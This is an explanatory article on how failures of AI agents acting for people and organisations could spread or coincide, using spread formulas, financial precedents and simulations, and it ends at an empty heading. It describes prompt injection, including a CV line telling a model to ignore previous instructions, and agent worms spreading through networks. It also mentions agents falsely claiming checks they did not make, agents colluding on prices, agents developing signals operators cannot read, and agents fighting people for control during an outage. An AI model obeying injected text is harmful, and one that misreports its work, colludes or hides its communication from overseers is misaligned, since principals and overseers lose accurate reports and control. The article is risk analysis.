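# Systemic risk from AI agents that act for people and organisations

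## What agents acting for others are, and what makes a risk systemic

An AI agent is a computer system, usually built around a language model, that plans and takes actions through tools such as email, a web browser, a payment account or a command line. People and organisations use agents to answer messages, buy goods, negotiate, write software and run other computer systems. Systemic risk from agents is the risk that a failure spreads from where it began and disables or harms a large part of a connected system. Research on the subject borrows from computer security, the economics of banking crises and the psychology of how people work with machines.

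### How an agent works

A language model on its own only generates likely continuations of text. A developer makes an agent by putting the model inside a loop of ordinary software. Suppose a user asks an agent to move a dentist's appointment to the following week. The software gives the model the request, the developer's standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model generates a short plan and then a line in a fixed format that requests the free slots in the user's calendar. The software recognises the format, queries the calendar and adds the result to the text. The model runs again on the longer text and generates the next request, perhaps a request to email the surgery. The loop repeats until the model generates a final answer or the software reaches its step limit.

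A chatbot that only answers stops after one pass. If it drafts an email with the wrong date, a person still has to read and send the draft, and may spot the mistake. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) stress in the *International AI Safety Report* that an agent acts directly, so its failure can cause harm before anyone can step in. Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, a white paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, give the example of an agent that carries out a flawed plan to reallocate a company's servers. It changes live systems exactly as planned, but breaks an internal policy by putting one department's work ahead of another's.

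Software has acted without human approval for decades, for example by buying advertising space or shares. Engineers fixed the objective and permitted actions of those older systems in advance, so an observer could list most of what might go wrong. Tang and Saadé argue that agents with language models are new because they work out their intermediate steps as they go and can combine tools that are harmless separately. For example, an agent that has one tool for reading files and another for sending messages can leak the files. Many agents also keep notes from one session to the next, so a false entry can affect their actions long after the conversation that produced it.

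### Principals, delegation and agent networks

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Delegation means giving an agent a task and the authority to carry it out, such as a login, a spending limit or permission to change files. This authority is often broader than the task requires. An agent given access to a mailbox to find one invoice may be able to read all the mail in it. Tang and Saadé point out that an agent may also log in once and then carry out thousands of actions, moving further from the principal's original request as it goes. They also caution that in law an agent is someone whose actions can bind a principal, and that the computing term implies no such status.

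An agent network is a set of agents with different principals that can message, pay or instruct one another. Nobody has authority over every agent in the network, whereas a company that runs a lead agent and several helpers can switch them all off. Developers have published common protocols for communication and payments between agents, including Google's Agent2Agent and Agent Payments. Agents can also affect one another without a protocol, for example when one reads an email to its principal that another principal's agent wrote.

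### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text placed in material that an agent reads, which the agent then treats as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model follows that line as a command, although the recruiter supplied the CV as data.

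Prompt injection resembles an older attack, in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Engineers prevent that attack by fixing the structure of the command before the user's input goes in, so the database can never read the input as a command. This defence depends on a formal grammar that tells commands and data apart. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that natural language has no such grammar, and that developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

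Developers mark which text comes from the user and which from a web page or tool. These labels help, but according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), they create no hard security boundary. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue that this is because models judge who is speaking by how the text sounds rather than by its label.

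*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) defines a score that measures this weakness. A model *g* takes an instruction *s* and some data *d*, and a short probe *x* contains a command of its own. The model is run once with the probe added to the instruction, *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*), and once with the probe added to the data, *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*). A model that separates instructions from data well should obey the probe in the first run and only process it in the second, so its outputs should be very different. The separation score is the expected difference between the outputs, and a low score means the probe's position hardly matters. If a system joins both inputs into one text, the two runs are identical and the score is zero.

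Researchers disagree about how permanent the problem is. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) presents a proof that perfect prevention is impossible where instructions and data share one internal representation and nothing enforces a separation between them. The proof does not rule out prevention through a different architecture or controls outside the model, and it does not give the rate at which attacks succeed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats separation as an open research problem and calls most current methods best-effort heuristics. David C advises designers to assume that an injection could do as much harm as an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools.

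If one of those tools sends messages to other agents, an attacker who takes over one agent can use it to reach the rest.

### What makes a risk systemic

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance. In a 2009 paper for the G20 governments, the International Monetary Fund and two other international bodies defined it as the risk that damage to some or all of the financial system will interrupt financial services in a way that could seriously harm the wider economy. The definition rests on what economists call a negative externality, meaning that part of the cost of a failure falls on people who had no say in the decisions that led to it. The Bank for International Settlements concluded in *Systemic risk* that the risk to the whole system is therefore much higher than the sum of the risks to each institution.

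Finance is also the source of the distinction between two ways a system can fail. Kaufman and Scott (2003), in *What Is Systemic Risk, and Do Bank Regulators Retard or Contribute to It?*, found that by systemic risk some writers meant a big shock that hits most of the system at nearly the same time, while others meant a chain reaction in which losses pass from one institution to the next. The chapter *Systemic Risk and the Financial System* calls these models "tsunami" and "domino".

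For agents, the domino case is a cascade, in which a failure passes from one agent or organisation to the next. Suppose a traveller's agent books a flight for 12 May instead of 12 June and forwards the confirmation. The hotel's agent reserves a room for May, a client's agent moves a meeting to match, and an accounting agent pays the deposits. Only the first agent made a mistake, but each of the others made the wrong date look better established by acting sensibly on what it received.

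The tsunami case is a correlated failure, in which many agents fail at the same time from a shared cause, without passing anything to one another. Suppose a provider releases a faulty model update that swaps day and month when reading dates. Thousands of travellers get wrong bookings on the same morning. Cutting the links between their agents would not help. The travellers are exposed because of monoculture, the reliance of many agents on the same model, provider, software or data.

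Correlated failures and cascades can combine. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025), an article on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, describes a fictional bug at a provider that manages traffic for much of the Internet. Many companies lose service together, which is a correlated failure. Their agents then rush to rent servers elsewhere, agents at the other cloud firms mistake the rush for an attack and lock customers out, and a cascade begins. The scenario isn't evidence of how likely such an event is, but it illustrates how a cascade can grow out of agents that each work as intended. In Communications of the ACM's *The Rise of the AI-Enabled Agentic Internet*, the AI policy lecturer Merve Hickok makes the similar point that individually acceptable systems can carry risks once they operate together.

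There is a real precedent of a sort in the Flash Crash of 2010, which Tang and Saadé cite. Fast trading programs reacted to one another's sales and wiped out roughly $1 trillion in market value before prices steadied within minutes. Those were older, narrower programs in a single market. For present-day agents, Bengio and colleagues say that errors can propagate between agents and that a shared base model may produce correlated failures, but they found only limited empirical evidence of either in deployed systems. (They also use "systemic" more broadly, to include effects on jobs, and the EU's AI Act gives the term a legal meaning of its own.)

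### Over-trust and two of its sources

A wrong date is less likely to reach the accounting agent if a person looks at it on the way. Reliance is how often the principal accepts the agent's work without checking it. Reliability is how consistently the system does its job under the conditions its designers had in mind. Over-trust means relying on a system more than its reliability warrants.

Suppose a wrong booking costs $200 to fix. If an agent gets one booking in 1,000 wrong, the expected loss is 20 cents per booking, and a principal who never checks is probably behaving sensibly. If the agent gets one in 20 wrong, the expected loss is $10 per booking, and never checking is over-trust. Because high trust in a reliable system is not a mistake, a survey finding that people trust their agents a great deal can't establish over-trust unless someone also measures how often the agents err.

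An agent's reliability changes with the setting, so it is hard to keep trust matched to reliability. Bengio and colleagues report that agents fail more often on longer tasks, and Tang and Saadé report that an agent can do well on a test and then fail when the context changes slightly. An agent that handles ordinary mail almost perfectly may still fail on a message that an attacker wrote for it. A principal who learned to trust an agent on easy work can therefore over-trust it on harder work without changing any habit. The sum above also includes only the principal's own loss. If the hotel and the client lose money as well, a check that isn't worthwhile for the principal alone may still be worthwhile for all of them together, which is the same externality as in finance.

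Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output and discount evidence against it. For example, a driver shows automation bias by following a satnav past road-closure signs. Bengio and colleagues cite research in aviation and monitoring work, where operators overlooked problems that an automated system had failed to flag and followed its incorrect advice. A liking for mental shortcuts is a strong predictor of this bias, which can occur even when the operator doesn't think of the machine as a person.

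Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human traits such as intentions, feelings or loyalty to a machine. For example, an agent may generate the sentence "I've double-checked the dates for you" when no check took place. A reader who takes this as a kind of promise, as they would from a colleague, is attributing a conscience to the agent. Anthropomorphism does not always lead to over-trust, since a user can thank an agent warmly and still check every invoice. When it does, the user relaxes because the agent seems to be on their side, whereas automation bias arises because the agent seems accurate and checking takes effort. A plainer, less chatty interface might therefore reduce anthropomorphism without reducing automation bias.

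### How widely agents are in use

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used agent products. Evidence on use inside companies comes mostly from surveys of managers. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), the annual survey by the consultancy McKinsey, reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue are scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. About two in ten respondents say their organisations are scaling agents that write software.

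Fewer organisations connect their agents or let them act independently. In a Deloitte survey of 501 executives, reported by Inc. Russia, about 15% said they used several agents in coordination at scale, while 42% were testing a small number. In a 2026 survey of more than 1,300 executives by the IT company Tata Consultancy Services, reported by the Russian trade site Sostav, only 10% of organisations let agents make decisions across several business functions without human sign-off. The same survey is relevant to monoculture, because 90% said that the ability to work with different models and providers mattered to their investment decisions, but 7% had a company-wide plan to keep operating during a change of provider.

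These percentages are hard to compare because "scaling" an agent differs from letting it decide alone, and because all three firms sell AI services. They are consistent with many large companies using agents and most still keeping a person somewhere in the process.

It is less clear how firmly organisations keep that person in place. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports a survey by the news site VentureBeat of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In August, 56% said they already let some changes to live systems go through after automated checks, without human review, or were preparing to do so within a year, down from 75% in July. The drop may owe as much to who answered as to any change of mind, and the figures combine organisations that already do this with those still preparing to.

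The claim to test is that connections between agents let failures spread, and that over-trust removes the person who would have stopped them. It could be wrong, because agents might catch one another's mistakes often enough that most failures stop after a step or two, or people might drop their checks only where little is at stake. The claim also fits cascades better than correlated failures, since a faulty update can cause harm without any connection between agents. In that case, over-trust prolongs the harm, because the update keeps producing wrong bookings until somebody checks one.

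## Theory: how one agent's failure can spread to others

How far an error such as a wrong date spreads depends on how the agents are connected and what each one does with the messages it receives. Researchers can use theory to identify the conditions that let a failure spread, but not to measure how often real networks meet them.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a report by more than 40 researchers for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts the failures of groups of agents by the agents' goals. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to reach it, for example when two agents at one company each leave a bill for the other to pay. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as when rival buyers' agents flood a ticket site with requests until it stops responding. In collusion, agents cooperate when they should compete, for example when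 sellers' agents all keep their prices high.

The same report lists seven risk factors that can lead to these failures, largely regardless of the agents' exact goals:

- Information asymmetries: one agent knows something that another does not, and may deceive or misjudge it.
- Network effects: small changes in the agents or their connections alter the behaviour of the whole group.
- Selection pressures: training and competition favour agents with harmful habits.
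- Destabilising dynamics: agents adapt to one another and set off feedback loops.
- Commitment and trust: agents can't rely on one another's promises, or they make threats that nobody can call off.
- Emergent agency: a group acquires goals or abilities that none of its members has alone.
- Multi-agent security: groups of agents give attackers new openings.

Network effects and destabilising dynamics are most directly relevant to how one agent's failure spreads to others. The wrong date in the travel example involves no conflict between goals, since every agent serves its own principal faithfully. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that some risks come from agents' incompetence or vulnerability, regardless of their goals.

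### Network effects

A network consists of nodes, here the agents and the people they deal with, and the connections between them. Hammond and colleagues expect three changes as agents replace people at the nodes. Networks may grow larger, because software is cheap to copy. Messages may travel faster. Connections may become denser, because a general-purpose agent can deal with more kinds of partner than a specialised program can.

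An agent may pass on false information, such as the wrong date. It may also pass on a distorted instruction when it delegates part of a task to a second agent, which delegates part of that to a third. The third agent can follow its instruction exactly and still do something the principal never wanted.

The connections between agents can also change. If agents prefer to deal with those that answer faster or cost less, a few may become far more central than anyone planned. A developer's update might connect or disconnect many agents at once. Hammond and colleagues warn that a gradual change in connections can cause a sudden change in the whole network.

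### Destabilising dynamics

In a feedback loop, a system's output becomes part of its next input. Suppose a 1% fall in a price makes some agents sell, and their sales push the price down by another 0.6%. That second fall triggers sales that lower it by another 0.36%, and each later fall is again 0.6 times the one before. The falls add up to 2.5% and the price settles. If each fall is instead 1.5 times as large as the one before, the price keeps dropping until the agents have nothing left to sell or someone halts trading.

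Hammond and colleagues use the Flash Crash of 2010 as their main example. They caution that later studies concluded that fast trading programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it.

Agents that learn from one another can also cycle without ever settling, as automatic bidders can even in auctions that reward honest bids. Their behaviour can become chaotic, which means that tiny differences at the start lead to very different results and nobody can predict the outcome for long. Mathematical studies suggest that chaos becomes more common as the number of learning agents grows. But most of that work uses small abstract games, and Hammond and colleagues knew of no case in the most advanced AI systems.

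### Five feedback patterns

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems in Berlin, examines how such loops might begin. It distinguishes reinforcing feedback, which amplifies a change, from damping feedback, which counteracts it. A system with both can settle into a balance, but if there is only reinforcing feedback, a change tends to keep growing.

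They illustrate four patterns with a future electricity market where agents trade power for households and companies. Herding begins when a favourable forecast leads several agents to buy. The price rises slightly, agents that follow trends buy too, and news of the rise attracts more buyers. The price drifts away from the cost of generating power until a shock brings it down.

In tacit collusion, one seller's agent tries a higher price. A rival's agent learns that matching the increase pays better than undercutting it, and both keep their prices high without an agreement. Markets become chaotic when trend-followers trade with agents that bet against trends and with others that send misleading signals to exploit them. Prices then swing between bubbles and crashes.

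The fourth pattern is emergent communication, in which agents develop their own signals to coordinate the power grid. The signals are efficient but people can't read them, so operators may not notice a fault or a false signal before it spreads.

The remaining pattern, implicit social scoring, is set in the welfare system and is the one most like the wrong-date cascade. One office's agent wrongly marks an applicant as high risk. Agents at other offices reuse the mark, and each new decision looks like further evidence for it. Closer scrutiny of the applicant then turns up more irregularities, which seem to confirm the first judgement.

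Darius and colleagues do not measure how likely any of these scenarios is. They base the welfare scenario partly on real cases, including a Dutch fraud-detection system that the authorities used only in poor neighbourhoods. That case shows how an automated judgement can harm people, but it did not involve agents passing judgements to one another. Darius and colleagues also concede that trading agents may have rules for leaving a rising market, which would end herding early.

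Reinforcing feedback can also occur outside markets. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, a post on his blog about software failures, Hochstein (2026) predicts an outage in which AI agents try to repair a fault that is too complex for them, make it worse, and keep trying. By the time a person steps in, the failed repairs have obscured the original fault, and the person may have to fight the agents for control. Hochstein doesn't estimate how often this might happen.

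### A formula for spread

The sum for the falling price also describes a message that passes from agent to agent. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, treat spread from one compromised agent as a branching process, a model that researchers also use for epidemics. Let *k* be the number of other agents that each affected agent contacts, and *p* the chance that a recipient acts on the message and passes it on. The average number of agents that each affected agent goes on to affect is then

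*R* = *k* × *p*

Suppose each agent contacts three others and *p* is 0.2, so that *R* is 0.6. The first agent affects 0.6 others on average, these affect 0.36 more, and so on, for a total of about 2.5 agents including the first. If *p* rises to 0.5, *R* is 1.5 and each step is, on average, larger than the last. By the eighteenth step, the average number of newly affected agents is above 1,000. Even then, about one chain in four dies out by chance, for example because all three of the first recipients ignore the message.

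When *R* is below 1, every chain of failures ends, but the average number of agents that fail rises steeply as *R* approaches 1, from 10 at *R* = 0.9 to 100 at *R* = 0.99. A small change may therefore be enough to make a network unable to contain failures, even if it has contained every one so far.

Principals lower *p* when they check their agents' work. Suppose that in the example with *R* = 1.5, principals read half of the messages before their agents act on them, and always catch the bad ones. *R* falls to 0.75 and the chain dies out. Checking slightly more than a third would be enough. If the principals come to trust their agents and stop checking, *R* returns to 1.5, even though the agents are no worse than before.

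A broadcast channel raises *k*. If an agent posts to a channel that ten others read, any *p* above 0.1 lets an outbreak grow. Wang and Saxena compare this threshold with published rates of successful prompt injection. They conclude that one compromised agent could start an outbreak on such a channel even if every reader used the leading model that proved most resistant in one set of tests. Their conclusion depends on treating the injection rate as *p*. The real *p* is lower if agents sometimes obey a planted instruction without passing it on.

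The formula also separates how often failures begin from how far they spread. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese company Tencent, argues that agents that rarely go wrong on their own can still suffer a large collective failure. In its tests, agents that seldom began a harmful action often continued one that the researchers had inserted into their working history, though the tests did not demonstrate a self-sustaining chain of failures.

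### Why highly connected agents matter

We have assumed so far that every agent has the same number of contacts. In a real network, one agent may write only to its principal's family while another answers a whole company's mail, so the average number of contacts can be badly misleading.

*Random graphs as models of networks* represents an outbreak by colouring in every connection along which the disease passes. The people who fall ill are those linked to the first patient by coloured connections. When *p* is low, the coloured connections form only small clusters. Above a value called the epidemic threshold, one cluster can cover a sizeable share of the network.

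*The spread of epidemic disease on networks* shows how to calculate the threshold for any distribution of connections. In its simplest form, it is

*p* = ⟨*k*⟩ / (⟨*k*²⟩ − ⟨*k*⟩)

Here *k* is the number of connections an agent has, ⟨*k*⟩ is the average of *k*, and ⟨*k*²⟩ is the average of *k*². The square appears because an agent with more connections is more likely to receive the message and, once affected, can send it to more agents. The agent received the message along one of its *k* connections, so it can pass it on along the other *k* − 1.

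| Network | ⟨*k*⟩ | ⟨*k*²⟩ | Threshold for *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent has 5 connections | 5 | 25 | 0.25 |
| 90% have 2 connections and 10% have 30 | 4.8 | 93.6 | about 0.054 |
| 90% have 2 connections and 10% have 5 | 2.3 | 6.1 | about 0.61 |

The first two networks have almost the same average number of connections, but a large outbreak becomes possible in the second at less than a quarter of the *p*. Only one agent in ten has 30 connections, but a message that follows a random connection reaches one of these agents more than 60% of the time, and that agent can pass it to 29 others. Multiplying *p* by the average number of connections therefore underestimates the risk. At *p* = 0.1, the result for the second network is 0.48, well below 1, although *p* is almost twice the true threshold. In the third network, the best-connected agents have only 5 connections each, and most messages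 would have to succeed before a large outbreak became possible.

If connections form at random, the threshold is 1/⟨*k*⟩, or 0.2 for an average of five connections (*Temporal percolation of the susceptible network in an epidemic spreading*, 2012). *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) describes networks in which a few nodes have so many connections that ⟨*k*²⟩ grows without limit as the network expands. The threshold then falls towards zero, and almost any infectious message can spread. A real agent network is finite, so its threshold stays above zero, but an agent that posts to thousands of readers could make it very low.

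### Small errors without an attacker

Errors can also build up along a chain in which each agent hands its work to the next. If each hand-off is correct 99% of the time, the chance that all 50 hand-offs in a chain are correct is 0.99^50, or about 60%. At 99.9% reliability, the chance is about 95%.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that no agent corrects an earlier one. It can overestimate the risk when agents check what they receive, for example by looking up the original booking. If each recipient catches and repairs half of the errors, the chance of 50 correct hand-offs rises from 60% to about 78%. The risk can also be higher than calculated if one mistake makes the next more likely.

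In a small experiment by Hammond and colleagues, GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles, such as a humorous one or one for teenagers. After each rewrite, the model answered ten factual questions about the article. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, so each rewrite lost on average about 6% of the remaining correct answers. This figure is a poor guide to current agents because the model is old and asking for a new style invites changes. But the experiment shows how quickly modest losses can add up when each step works only from the previous version.

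### What the models leave out

The formulas keep *p* fixed, but in practice it can change. Once a bad message becomes known, providers can filter it and principals grow more careful, so *p* falls. An attacker may then rewrite the message to push *p* back up.

They also assume that unaffected agents never run out. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), an experiment on attacks that spread through material that agents share, *R* fell below 1 as unaffected agents ran out. A few agents caused most of the spread, which fits the point about highly connected agents.

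*R* also doesn't measure how fast a failure spreads, because it counts steps and not minutes. Eighteen steps take less than 20 minutes if agents forward each message within a minute, but more than two weeks if a person has to approve each forward and takes a day to do it, which gives people time to react. Limiting how many messages an agent may send in an hour slows the spread, and it also lowers *k* if someone stops the agent before it has reached all its contacts.

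*AgentWorm* (2026) projects how an attack would spread through a network where every agent contacts five others per round and operators detect and clean affected agents. It uses measured attack success rates of 40% to 84%, depending on the model. Even at 40%, if operators clean only 5% of the affected agents each round, about 95% of all agents end up affected at any one time. If operators clean half of them each round, the same equation gives about 37%. They would have to clean more than two thirds each round to eliminate the attack. The projection assumes that a cleaned agent can be affected again by the same attack, so a fix that prevented this would work better than these figures suggest.

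The threshold formula is exact only for networks shaped like trees, where a message can't reach the same agent by two routes. Agents at one company are likely to have many contacts in common, so some messages go to agents that already have them, which slows the spread. But an agent may be more likely to believe a claim from three colleagues than from one, and a fixed *p* doesn't account for this. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) fits a spread model to cooperating agents in three layouts: a star, a chain and a fully connected network. Its groups have only five agents, too few to show whether a failure would continue through thousands.

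### Has the Internet already solved this?

Engineers have contained the Internet's many outages and its worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. Darius and colleagues themselves expect virus scanners, backups and other mechanisms to prevent a complete failure of the Internet even if a coordinated attack affected all its servers and routers. In the spread model, a software patch can bring *p* to zero on every machine that installs it.

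Wang and Saxena reply that agent worms exploit an agent's readiness to follow instructions in ordinary language, which is also what makes the agent useful. Programmers therefore can't patch this weakness in the usual way, as they can the bug behind a classic worm, which can be removed without changing what the program is for. Training can lower *p*, but they cite successful prompt injections against models of the GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 3 generations, so the weakness persisted in newer models.

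This is a good reason not to expect a single fix, but containment only requires *R* to stay below 1. Operators can lower *R* by closing a channel, withdrawing an agent's logins or requiring human approval, even if the agents remain open to injection. A provider that runs the model behind thousands of agents could also block a known message for all of them at once. However, the filter may miss reworded copies, and a language model can reword the message each time it sends it. Past success in containing worms is therefore least reassuring for attacks that change their wording and spread faster than operators can respond. No attacker adapts an ordinary mistake, such as a wrong date, so older methods of checking and correcting records should work better against it if people still use them.

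## Theory: how many agents can fail at the same time

Limiting the messages between agents can stop a cascade, but it can't prevent a failure caused by a faulty update that every agent receives directly from its provider. How bad such a failure gets depends on how many agents share the cause and how often agents that look different make the same mistake.

### Monoculture

The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's whole harvest if every farmer plants the same variety. Computer security researchers borrowed it for networks in which every machine runs the same software. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, applied it to decisions such as hiring. They proved that when several decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, the overall result can get worse even if the algorithm is more accurate than what each would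 otherwise use.

Suppose a shared screening tool wrongly rejects 10% of suitable job applicants, while two employers' own methods each wrongly reject 20%, independently of one another. Both employers wrongly reject fewer suitable applicants with the shared tool. But with the tool, 10% of suitable applicants are rejected by both employers, compared with 4% (0.2 × 0.2) without it. With five employers, the figures are 10% and about 0.03%.

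Some later theory is more reassuring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how much welfare a hiring market can lose when employers follow shared advice, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that setting. It leaves open whether the same is true in other models of monoculture. These results are about overall welfare, but systemic risk depends mostly on what happens on the worst days.

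### Same average, different worst day

Suppose 1,000 agents each fail on 1% of days. If they fail independently, about 10 fail on a typical day, and the number is nearly always between 1 and 20. A day with more than 30 failures would occur less than once in 10,000 years. A support team that can repair 30 agents a day can therefore expect to keep up.

Now suppose that all 1,000 agents use the same model and fail only when it has a particular fault, which also happens on 1% of days. The average is still 10 failures a day, but nothing goes wrong on 99 days out of 100, and all 1,000 agents fail on the remaining day. The same support team would need more than a month to clear the backlog.

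Testing a single agent would not distinguish these two situations, because each agent fails equally often in both. Someone would have to compare the agents' records to tell them apart.

Real cases probably lie in between. If one failure in ten comes from a shared fault and the rest are independent, about nine agents fail on an ordinary day, but all 1,000 fail on one day in 1,000, or roughly once every three years. A two-year record has about an even chance of containing no such day.

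### The limit on diversification

The formula for this comes from statistics, and investors use it to calculate how much risk they can remove by holding shares in more companies. Let σ² be the variance of one agent's error, which measures how widely it varies. Let ρ be the average correlation between the errors of each pair of agents, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together.

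To find the variance of the average error of *n* agents, add up the errors first. The variance of the sum contains *n* terms of σ², one for each agent, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair of agents. Dividing by *n*² gives

variance of the average = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]

As *n* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the first stays the same, so adding agents can't reduce the variance of the average below ρσ². The table gives this variance as a percentage of one agent's variance.

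| Number of agents | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 19% | 55% |
| 100 | 1% | 10.9% | 50.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10.09% | 50.05% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 10% | 50% |

Even a small correlation between agents' errors matters a lot in a large group. If one failure in ten has a shared cause, the correlation (ρ) is about 0.1, and the average error of 1,000 agents varies as much as that of about 10 independent agents.

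The formula is limited because many patterns of failure can produce the same ρ. A correlation of 0.1 could come from a rare day when all the agents fail or from frequent days when somewhat more agents fail than usual, and only the first would overwhelm the support team.

### How often different models make the same error

Using models from different companies reduces the risk of simultaneous failure only if the models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on more than 350 models. They compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. In a set of 71 models, both models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and about 13%.

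Comparing the models with random picking overstates how closely their errors are linked, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and would mislead unrelated test-takers too. The differences between pairs of models are more informative. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. Accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Buyers who all choose the best models available may therefore get less variety than they would expect from the number of brands.

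Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen model. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been unrelated, about 0.3% would have got none. Some of the applicants without interviews may have been poor candidates, so error may not explain the whole gap.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured the correlation for trading decisions by giving seven models the same 64 market scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between a share's price and its true value, then compared the remainders. Averaging the remainders across any number of such models would not bring the variance below 0.010, about half the 0.021 for a single model.

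More capable models were again more alike, while having the same provider made no clear difference. This evidence is weaker than the reported statistics make it look, because the 21 pairs came from only seven models, so each model appears in six pairs. But it agrees with what Kim and colleagues found on much larger sets.

Similar behaviour is not always harmful. Ross and colleagues also simulated a market for a single share, in which language-model agents traded alongside traders that bought and sold at random. When the agents had accurate information, prices stayed closer to the share's true value as more agents joined. The researchers then gave every agent commentary claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high and telling it to use a lower one. When only language-model agents traded, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times that of a market of random traders. The agents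 all made the same mistake, so their trades did not cancel out.

The experiment shows how much damage a shared false belief can do, but not how likely such a belief is. Every agent read the same unanimous commentary in every round, and no trader in the simulation had a better source.

These tests also do not measure whether errors happen at the same time. Two models that would both misread a certain kind of invoice fail together only if they both receive such invoices on the same day. Shared errors are therefore most dangerous where many agents respond to the same event at once, as they do in financial markets.

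### Precedents in finance

In October 1987, investors held $60–90 billion of shares under portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling shares by formula as prices fell. These investors sold together in that month's crash. In August 2007, funds that used similar statistical strategies and owned similar shares also sold together. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) describes both episodes as forerunners of what AI agents might do.

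The best-known case is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, which Ross and colleagues describe as algorithms with similar rules acting in the same way at the same time. Later studies found that fast trading programs only contributed to the crash, so it is better evidence that similar programs can deepen a fall in prices than that they can start one.

In markets, correlated failures are hard to separate from cascades. When traders sell for a shared reason, the price falls, and the lower price can set off further sales even if the traders never communicate.

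### A model of agents that manage household wealth

Kohli, an independent researcher, built a simulation of this process for agents that invest on behalf of households. The market has 20 large US shares, and their underlying returns are random blocks of real daily returns from 1990 to 2022. Each client has an agent, which goes through the same steps:

- It forms a view of each share. Part of the view is common to all language models, part is specific to the agent's provider, and part reflects the client's circumstances.
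- It works out how much of each share to hold. It updates this plan only when the client talks to it, which happens more often after large market moves.
- It runs a risk check every day. Half of the agents sell when the market becomes more volatile, and 30% halve their holdings once the client has lost more than 15% from the peak.
- It trades at once, and its trades move prices.

Kohli took most of the settings from published data. One provider has 80.5% of chatbot use, and the shared part of the models' views comes from measurements by Ross and colleagues. The share of the market that the agents manage is an assumption, because no data yet exist on how much money such agents control. It is 5% in the main version and between 1% and 15% in others.

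The average correlation between two agents' views in the model is

ρ = (1 − *h*)[*c* + (1 − *c*)*H*]

Here *h* is the share of the variation in views that is personal to the client, *c* is the share of the remainder that is common to all models, and *H* measures provider concentration as the chance that two randomly chosen clients use the same provider. With *h* = 0.4, *c* = 0.48 and *H* = 0.66, ρ is about 0.49. The agents' views then vary like those of 1/0.49, or about two, independent investors, however many clients there are. If every client had a different provider, *H* would be close to zero, but the equivalent number of independent investors would rise only to 3.5 because the models would still have part of their views in common.

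Kohli also derives a multiplier for synchronised selling, which adds up the kind of feedback loop described in the previous section. If each fall in prices triggers sales that cause another fall κ times as large, then

total fall = first fall / (1 − κ)

The total fall is twice the first fall when κ is 0.5 and five times the first fall when κ is 0.8, and it has no limit at κ = 1. κ increases with the agents' share of the market and with the proportion of them that follow a selling rule, and it decreases when more buyers are ready to trade.

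The simulation never came close to that point. Kohli assumes that four times as much selling moves the price only twice as much, which is roughly what studies of large trades have found. The feedback therefore weakens as sales grow. In one harsher test, Kohli dropped this assumption and gave every agent a selling rule, but κ reached only 0.06.

The agents nevertheless made bad weeks worse. Kohli found that when agents managed 1% of the market, they caused a five-day fall of more than 0.6% only 1% of the time. That threshold rose to 1.4% when they managed 5% of the market and 2.2% when they managed 15%. Ordinary volatility barely changed over a decade, so a regulator who watched only volatility would have missed the effect.

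Kohli compared the agents with an older kind of automated adviser that had the same views but reviewed each client about once a month. The agents' selling was 1.5 to 1.9 times as severe, but the margin of error was wide, and at a 5% share the true ratio could be close to 1. When Kohli replayed the 2020 market crash with agents managing 10% of the market, the agents deepened the crash by nearly 9 percentage points. In the slower 2008 crisis, they made the market's low point slightly shallower because they had sold early.

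### Which countermeasures worked in the model

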